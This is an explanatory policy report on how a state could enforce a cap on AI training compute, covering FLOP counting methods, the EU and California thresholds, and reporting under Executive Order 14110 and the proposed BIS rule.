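# Policing a National Cap on AI Training Compute Through Reporting and Attestation

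## What a cap on training compute is and how a state could learn of a violation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce an AI model. A cap on training compute is a legal limit on that number, and it applies regardless of what the model can do. Enforcing a cap inside one country is mostly a problem of information. Training happens in data centres, on the same kind of machines that run chatbots for customers, and an official looking at the machines cannot see what they are computing or how much of it they have already done. The authority must therefore rely on reports, attestations (statements that a report is true, made by an officer or auditor who is answerable for them or signed cryptographically by a chip), and whatever ways it has to check them.

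A current AI model is a set of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the program turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers. The computer runs an example through the model, measures the error, changes each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of data. Each change takes additions and multiplications, and each of these is one operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A training run is the computation that produces or further trains one model. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from broad data, and then adapt the model through post-training, or fine-tuning.

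Developers train models on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to train one model together. A cluster's speed is measured in operations per second, while a training run is measured in total operations, like a car's speed and the distance it has driven. A law can impose duties based on either measure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes the same distinction for regulators, noting that the total helps show whether someone has crossed a training threshold, while the speed helps show how much capacity they have at a given moment.

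### Why regulators count operations

A government would like to limit dangerous abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that restricting models by what they can do would be preferable. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, and afterwards is too late for a rule aimed at prevention. The number of operations used in training is a substitute that a regulator can define and measure, and that a developer can estimate before starting.

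Large amounts of compute are also expensive. According to the same group, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity. Few companies can spend that much, and any that did would do so deliberately.

The supply of chips is concentrated too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines. The paper also reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch placed only 15% of the total in identified facilities, though it was looking only for large ones. A national authority would be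 better placed than a research group to find chips, since it can order owners to report, obtain distributors' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres.

However, training compute is becoming a worse stand-in for ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year. If that holds, two years after a cap is set, a run at the cap will match what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some frontier models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that developers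 can get more ability out of a finished model by using more compute each time it runs, which a count of training operations leaves out. Ansari would keep compute thresholds, but only as a first screen.

These objections concern whether a cap would achieve its purpose, not whether a state could enforce it. The two questions are linked because a government has to lower its cap over time to keep it effective, and a lower cap can be violated by more companies and with smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first, well before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does.

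### Caps and reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold is a level above which a developer must declare a run, or an owner must declare a cluster, while the activity itself stays lawful. It is easy to confuse with a cap because both are expressed as a number of operations. An honest developer gives up little by declaring a run above a reporting threshold, but declaring a run above a cap means admitting a violation, so an authority should expect few such declarations. A workable cap therefore probably needs a reporting threshold below it, so that the authority learns of large runs while they are still legal.

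No country appears to have a compute cap in force as of early December 2026. The compute thresholds that governments have adopted trigger duties but don't forbid training. The best-known one in force is the EU's, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer of such a model takes on extra obligations but may still train it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations until a later order revoked it in January 2025. California (SB 53), New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

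A federal cap does not look close. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier development in September 2026, saying America must stay ahead of China. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, would prohibit systems based on what they can do, according to Sanders and Casar's summary (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

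According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime with an existing compute threshold has set up an independent technical way to verify that developers count their compute correctly or disclose every run they should. This gap may be tolerable when reporting a run only means filing some paperwork, but it would be much less tolerable under a cap, where a developer that honestly reported a run above the limit would have to give it up.

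### The clearest proposal for a cap

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a treaty centred on the United States and China. Most of the work it requires would be domestic, because every party would have to ban the prohibited training within its own jurisdiction, so it can also be read as a design for a national regime. Scher and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the checks they designed for treaties would also suit domestic regulation. Policing a domestic cap is in some ways easier, because the party under suspicion is a company with no intelligence service or army.

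| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Report and approval before the start, then monitoring |
| Post-training run above 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Any training run above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The separate limit on post-training applies to existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them free to download. A state cannot undo that training, but it can forbid large modifications, and the draft treats any further training of these models as post-training. The main cap is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the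 proposed limit. The draft allows supervised exceptions to the main cap for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its training code, give the authority's staff supervised access to its data and estimate the total operations in the run. It would then wait for written approval from inspectors at the site. The treaty's inspectors are American and Chinese, but a national version would presumably use the country's own. The authority could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

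Separate rules would cover hardware. The state would have 120 days to register all clusters above the threshold, recording the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice. Companies could keep their large data centres, which would be monitored. Owners of smaller collections of chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

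The registration threshold of 16 chips follows from the cap. An H100-equivalent is a capacity of 989 trillion operations per second, the H100's peak in a standard 16-bit number format. 16 H100s running at half of peak performance in a shorter format, which roughly doubles the speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Clusters small enough to escape registration are thus too slow to be of much use for a forbidden run. However, Scher and colleagues expect such a low threshold to be hard to police. They think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. By the same arithmetic, a country with a cap of 10²⁶ could set the threshold at about 1,600 chips, which is near the size where they are unsure about detection but well above the size where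 they think it may become quite difficult.

They call their numbers best guesses, and the structure matters more here: a ban on training above the cap, a requirement to report training runs in a range below it, and a register of the machines that could be used to exceed it.

### Where evidence of a violation could come from

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The authority must confirm that declared uses of compute are what they are claimed to be, and that there are no large undeclared uses. Four sources of information could help with one or both tasks.

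- **The developer** knows how many chips it used, for how long and for what purpose, and can put all of it in a self-report.
- **The cloud provider**, a company that rents out chips, can know from its allocation logs, billing records and usage data which customer had how many chips and for how long.
- **Physical and chip-level measurements**, from power meters, devices that intercept traffic between chips, or security features inside the chips, can reveal how heavily a cluster worked and, in the more ambitious designs, whether the work matches the declaration.
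- **Insiders**, such as engineers and data-centre staff, can know that a run exists, what it is for and whether the official report of it is false.

The developer knows the most about its training runs but also has the strongest reason to misreport them. A cloud provider's records can be used to check the developer's account, but when a developer trains in its own data centre, both sets of records belong to the same company. Baker and colleagues judge that violators will probably be able to get around on-chip and off-chip measurement until there has been substantial further research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could start much sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. A state that adopted a cap soon would therefore rely heavily on records, whistleblowers and interviews.

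Records are more useful when the authority can add them up. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. The unit suits this work because owners and cloud providers already track machines and time.

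### From chip-hours to the cap

Take a cap of 10²⁶ operations, for this and every later worked example. Take a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is very nearly an H100, and a utilisation of 40%, meaning that the run achieves 40% of that peak in practice. Then:

- One chip-hour yields 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- The cap equals 10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸), or about 69 million chip-hours.
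- A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches the cap in about 694 hours, or 29 days.

Ten thousand chips would need about 289 days, and a thousand chips nearly eight years. These times are on the long side, because the shorter number format and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues use would yield about two and a half times as much per chip-hour. The cap equals the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. After McCandlish's disclosure, it looks too high for a government that wants to stop frontier training, but the times scale in proportion to the cap. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which the same 100,000 chips would reach in just under three days. They would reach the draft agreement's 10²⁴ in about seven hours.

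Even with a cap of 10²⁶, a developer with 100,000 chips could do enough training to reach the cap three times in the 90 days between the draft's register updates, and the register would list the same chips in the same building throughout. To stop a training run on those chips before it crosses the cap, the authority would have to learn of it before it began or within its first four weeks.

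## Counting the compute of a training run

Developers have to estimate the number of operations in a training run because no meter counts them. They base the estimate either on the size of the model and its training data or on the number of chips and how long they ran. The two estimates for the same run can fall on opposite sides of a cap, so a law that sets a cap also has to specify how to count.

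### The model count and the hardware count

The model count uses two quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, that it learns from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Hence the usual formula:

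operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the simple formula to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and get 7.5 × 10²² operations. The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the training texts, but this is usually minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a detailed one gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters go into the formula.

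The hardware count is the chip-hour arithmetic from the previous section, written for a whole run:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds them up.

The model count requires the number of parameters, the number of tokens in each phase of training and, for unusual designs, details of the architecture. Normally only the developer has this information, and it may treat it as a trade secret. The hardware count requires the type and number of chips, the hours of use, the number format and the utilisation. A cloud provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and Erben and colleagues think developers are less protective of utilisation than of architecture and data. They would accept averages for the whole run instead of a log for every chip,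 because some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Before training starts, the model count requires only the developer's plan, while the hardware count also requires a forecast of utilisation.

### One run with two totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using 60,000 chips for 50 days. As before, each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 40%.

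- Model count: 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.
- Hardware count: 60,000 × 4,320,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

By the model count, the run is 10% under the cap of 10²⁶. By the hardware count, it is about 4% over.

Restarts could explain part of the gap. When hardware fails, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the training done since. The model count includes the repeated tokens only once, although the chips process them twice. The effect is usually small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced Meta's utilisation by about 1% when it trained Llama 3.

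Recomputation can matter more. Storing every intermediate result of the forward calculation takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward calculation would raise the number of operations per parameter and token from six to eight, and this run's total to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Repeating a little under half of the forward calculation would account for the whole gap.

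Alternatively, the 40% utilisation figure may be wrong. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range for language models. The two counts agree at 34.7%, and the hardware count exceeds the cap only above 38.6%, so overestimating utilisation by 1.5 percentage points would be enough to make this run look illegal when it was legal.

Asking the developer to measure its utilisation doesn't fully solve the problem. The standard measure converts the tokens processed per second into operations, using the model's parameters, and divides by the chips' peak speed. A hardware count that uses this figure reproduces the model count. It is an independent check only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as activity counters in the chips, which would also count recomputed work.

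### Why the law should name one method

Gaps of this size are common, so they are weak evidence of cheating. Erben and colleagues compared both counts for 23 models and found they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

The European Commission lets developers choose any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, as long as they document their assumptions. A developer could report 9 × 10²⁵ for the worked run and be within that margin if the true total were 1.17 × 10²⁶. Under a cap, developers near the limit would choose the lower count, and a court would struggle to punish them for using a method the law allowed.

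Erben and colleagues would require both the hardware count and the model count, and would compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The study's annex says harmonic mean instead. Either average puts the worked run just under 9.7 × 10²⁵, which is legal. If a regulator wants a single method, they mainly recommend the hardware count, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But it can't separate different jobs running on the same chips, so a law that exempts particular techniques would need either the model count or separate chips for the exempt work.

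The hardware count with few exemptions seems better for a cap, since someone other than the developer can often confirm most of the inputs. The law would still have to deal with utilisation. Fixing it at 40% for everyone would turn the cap into a limit of 69 million chip-hours. That would be easy to check, but a developer that achieved 50% could do a quarter more training than the cap is meant to allow.

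### What goes into the total

The total also depends on which operations count as part of the run, which a formula doesn't specify. The table below starts from the worked example's model count of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and compares a narrow rule with a broad one for each disputed item. The added amounts are illustrative, though the shares for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are based on published estimates.

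| Item | Narrow count | Broad count | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, at 1% of pre-training | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | Include |
| Reinforcement learning, at 20% of the whole | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.13 × 10²⁶ | Include |
| Synthetic data: a model of the same size writes 20 trillion tokens, and 5 trillion go into training | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | Include, unless public |
| An abandoned first attempt of 3 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.20 × 10²⁶ | Leave out |
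| Merging two variants, each with 6 × 10²⁴ of further training | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Include both |
| Distilling the model into one with 50 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Leave out the larger model's training |
| 8-bit arithmetic, with each operation counting as half or in full | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | Count in full |

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Ordinary fine-tuning adds little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations for Llama 3 405B, or 1% of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This can take much more compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. The same share would push the run in our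 worked example over the cap.

The rule must also specify whether to count the compute used for the attempts or only that used for the parameter updates that follow. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to produce each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the work. Erben and colleagues would count the attempts, because they depend on the current state of the model and are of little use for training another one. However, they would not require developers to track minor techniques in detail if these together use less than 20% of the total compute, on the grounds that thresholds distinguish between powers of ten. A cap requires much finer measurement, and 20% is about twice the room that the run in the worked example has left.

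**Synthetic data** is material that a model generates for use in training. The two European documents differ on how to count the compute used to generate it. The Commission includes the compute for discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 counts the compute for all 100. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, because otherwise a company that generates its own data would have a higher count than one that buys the same data. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

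**Failed runs.** The Commission leaves out compute that improved the model only through what people learned from it, and Erben and colleagues also ignore abandoned branches. This makes sense for classifying a finished model, but a cap forbids an activity, and a developer finds out that a run has failed only after doing much of it. A run abandoned at 1.1 × 10²⁶ has already crossed the limit, and an authority that sees only chip-hours couldn't tell it from a successful one. A cap should probably count failed runs, at least by checking each one against the limit separately.

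**Merged models.** Developers can average the parameters of several models, or use finished models as parts of a larger one. The Commission adds up the compute used to make the components. Erben and colleagues would do much the same for averaged models, counting a shared ancestor only once, but for a mixture of experts they would count only the largest component. A mixture built from ten models of 10²⁵ operations each would therefore count as 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. They concede that regulators might have to reconsider this rule if developers exploited it.

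In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Training the small model in the table takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the large model on the same tokens adds 10²⁵, which Erben and colleagues would count. Training the large model adds another 9 × 10²⁵, which neither they nor the Commission would count. The best argument for excluding the large model's training is that the cap already applied when the developer trained it.

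**Lower precision.** The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of number format. Erben and colleagues agree, because models trained with the same number of operations in different formats perform almost equally well. The format still matters for the hardware count, because chips have a higher peak speed with shorter numbers. If the 60,000 chips had used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, they would have performed about 2.07 × 10²⁶ operations, and an inspector who used the 16-bit peak speed would have recorded half of that. For models with one-bit parameters, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six might fall as low as 0.16. They derive this figure from energy savings, not a count of operations, so it is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally.

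### California's rule and the European one

Under California's SB 53, compute from a model's pre-training and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all counts toward a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The run in the worked example would be under the threshold after pre-training but would exceed it if the developer then added reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's scale.

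An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, treated later training separately. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a derivative, not a new model, until 2027. If a cap had a similar separate allowance, a developer could add nearly a third of the cap in later training without breaking it.

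The EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations, whereas California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). A cap should adopt the California wording because some low-precision formats use integers. SB 53 also covers developers that have started training and intend to exceed the threshold, so they can't wait for a final total before complying. But its definition includes no formula, margin of error or list of exclusions, so developers must decide for themselves whether to count compute used for synthetic data or abandoned runs.

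The European guidelines answer most of these questions, though the Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change. Their flexibility is less of a problem at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, because a model like the one in the example is far above it by any counting method. Runs are more likely to stop just short of a cap, and the details of counting would matter a great deal for those runs.

### Whether a fixed number stays meaningful

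Even an exact count would measure only one of the things that make a model capable. Better algorithms and the compute that a finished model uses when it runs also matter, as the previous section mentioned. Reinforcement learning makes training compute a still weaker guide to capability, since a modest amount of it can greatly improve a model's reasoning.

Recent evidence supports this objection. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that in October 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10²⁶ operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. By December 2026, as the previous section described, Anthropic had frontier models trained with fewer operations than that. In mid-2025, Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would work badly if algorithms improved faster than training runs grew, but they judged that the runs were still growing faster. The Anthropic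 disclosure makes that judgement seem less certain, at least for one leading developer. Erben and colleagues also warned that thresholds would stop working entirely if developers kept reusing old models and improved them with post-training that takes little compute, though they saw no sign of this at the time.

The usual reply is that governments can revise the threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. Erben and colleagues propose reviews twice a year, along with continuous assessment by an expert body.

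The European Commission can revise its threshold, but so far it hasn't done so quickly. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold. California may not be faster, because its department can only advise, and legislators removed a bill provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the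 definition of a covered developer by regulation.

People also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ because they think a threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and 10²⁵ captures too many. Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ for the United States. A threshold meant to identify the leading models has to rise as training runs grow, but a cap meant to hold abilities at a certain level has to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate cited earlier, a cap of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. The run in the worked example, legal by the model count at the start, would be almost three times the limit a year later.

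A falling cap would complicate planning. Erben and colleagues estimate that a large training run takes 2 to 6 months, and planning for the infrastructure begins 3 to 12 months before that. The government would need to announce reductions well in advance and say whether runs already under way keep their old limit.

Revising the threshold is a good answer to better algorithms, provided that the government does it. Revision can also deal with reinforcement learning if the counting rule includes the compute used for it. It doesn't cover the compute that a finished model uses when it runs. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a threshold for developers, except where training uses the same techniques. A government that wanted to limit this compute would need a separate rule for how companies run their models.

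## Federal reporting of training runs and clusters under Executive Order 14110

Once the law defines how to count training compute, the authority still has to get the numbers from companies. The United States collected such information federally for about a year under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required reports on very large training runs and on the clusters capable of carrying them out, but it didn't limit either. It falls short as a model for policing a cap, but mostly because of numbers and dates that a new law could change.

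### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties.

One duty applied to companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. Under the order's definition, a dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The developer had to keep the government informed about:

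- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company did in response.

The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power.

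Commerce was supposed to set the conditions under which models and clusters had to be reported, and to update them regularly. Until it set them, interim thresholds applied.

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Cluster | Peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second |

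Biological sequence data includes DNA and protein sequences. The threshold for models trained mainly on this data is 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold, so it applies to much smaller developers. On the example chips used so far, 10²³ operations take about 69,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on 100 chips.

The networking condition exists because chips training one model together must constantly exchange results, which is difficult over slow links. The order counted machines as connected if a chain of fast links joined them, even if some pairs had no direct link.

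The order required cluster owners to report their computing power, but it didn't specifically require developers to report the number of operations in a training run. This omission matters for a cap on training compute. A developer had to work out whether its model would pass 10²⁶ operations, and the government could then ask for more information.

### The legal basis

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president ensure American industry can supply the national defence. To gather information under the Act, the president can require reports, issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what the country's industry can do.

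Commerce used this last purpose to justify its reporting rule. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the department argued that military equipment and cybersecurity products would increasingly depend on advanced models. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were safe and reliable. The government would use the information partly to decide whether it should stimulate development.

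A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that important parts of the order went beyond the Act. It said that earlier administrations used the Act to address specific production and supply-chain crises, while Biden's order used it to regulate AI. Commerce would reply that the Act expressly covers industry studies, and a survey of who is training what looks much like one.

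That reply works for reporting but not for a cap, because a law meant to secure the supply of useful products is a weak basis for forbidding companies to make one. A president who imposed a training cap under the Act alone would invite a lawsuit with a fair chance of success. A cap should therefore have its own statute, with reporting and inspection powers written for the purpose.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

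Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published its proposed reporting rule on September 11, 2024. The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It would have covered universities and research centres as well as businesses.

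Conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have triggered a report, as would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. Models trained on biological data were to have a separate survey. The training-run trigger applied to "any AI model", so a developer couldn't have avoided reporting by arguing that its model was harmless, and a cap would need to rule out that argument too.

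Companies would have reported by email four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each notice would have covered that quarter's activities and any planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, seven days to answer any request for clarification, and 14 days to fix an incomplete filing. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

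Suppose a developer decides in February to start a run on June 1. It declares the run on April 15, and if BIS sends its questions at once, the answers arrive by May 15, about two weeks before training begins. Most honest developers could probably meet this schedule, since they start planning the infrastructure months before a large run.

Suppose the developer decides on April 20 to start on May 1, using 100,000 chips. The run passes 10²⁶ operations on May 30. The next notice isn't due until July 15, and the answers to the first questions could arrive as late as mid-August, about eleven weeks after the run crossed the threshold. The developer would have followed the rule throughout. This delay does little harm to a study of the industry, but an authority enforcing a cap would learn of the violation too late to prevent it.

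### Changes in the definitions

The proposal also raised the order's networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower networks. But it dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre, so two buildings with a fast enough link between them could have counted as one cluster. The proposal still referred to "data center networking", which left some room to argue about whether links between sites counted.

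The proposal measured a cluster's speed "without sparsity". Some AI chips can double their speed by skipping certain multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure, but the speed without sparsity is more realistic. The proposal didn't name a number format, so the threshold would have been about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak speed, or about 50,000 at their 8-bit peak speed.

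For training runs, the proposal settled one counting question by treating a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token uses the same convention, and a developer that counted the pair as one operation would have halved its total. The proposal had no rule for synthetic data, failed runs or recomputation.

The proposal also changed, perhaps unintentionally, what the threshold applied to. The order's threshold applied to a *model* trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the proposal's applied to a *training run*, defined as "any process" by which a model learns from data. The model in the earlier worked example took 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training, and reinforcement learning brought its total to 1.13 × 10²⁶. The developer would have had to report it under the order's wording, but under the proposal's could have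 argued that pre-training and reinforcement learning were separate processes, each below the threshold.

A more recent bill, the FRONTIER Act, addresses this directly and has two provisions that would suit a cap. The bill, which members of the House proposed in July 2026, keeps the threshold at 10²⁶ but counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It also covers developers that have only started training such a model (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

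### What companies reported in practice

Reporting began before Commerce had a rule. On January 26, 2024, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced that the government would use the Defense Production Act to obtain this information, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). A White House fact sheet from the same month, archived by the American Presidency Project, described both the developers' reporting duty and the duty to report large clusters as already binding.

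By September 2024, Commerce had received initial answers from major AI developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The Defense Production Act makes such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence, so outsiders can't judge how complete or accurate they were. The answers may not have been comparable either. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Compute reports probably lacked a common standard too, because the order contained no method for counting compute.

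BIS estimated in the proposal that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. That is a wide range for an agency that already had survey answers, though it may have been protecting confidential information. BIS noted that the threshold for training runs was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. It estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15.

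The small number of companies is encouraging for a cap, because an authority with 15 companies to watch could assign staff to each and get to know its facilities. Whether the number would stay small depends mostly on where the law sets the threshold for clusters.

Commerce never finalized the proposed rule. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still regulates computing, but its latest rule concerns remote access to American chips through data centres in other countries, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule doesn't bring back reports on training inside the United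 States.

### Why a regulator wants reports on both runs and clusters

For its study, BIS wanted reports on training runs to learn which companies were developing advanced models, and reports on clusters to learn which had the hardware to do so. An authority enforcing a cap would have further reasons to require both.

Developers often rent their chips, in which case the developer reports the run and the cloud provider reports the cluster. If the developer leaves out a run, the authority still knows the cluster exists and can ask what it was used for. A foreign developer renting American chips might not have had to report its run under the proposal, though a separate cloud rule that Commerce proposed under the same order would have covered some of these cases.

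Clusters are also harder to conceal than runs, so a false statement about a cluster is easier to expose. A run may last a month and leave little behind except files, whereas a cluster stays in its building for years, uses a lot of electricity and needs chips whose purchase a supplier can confirm.

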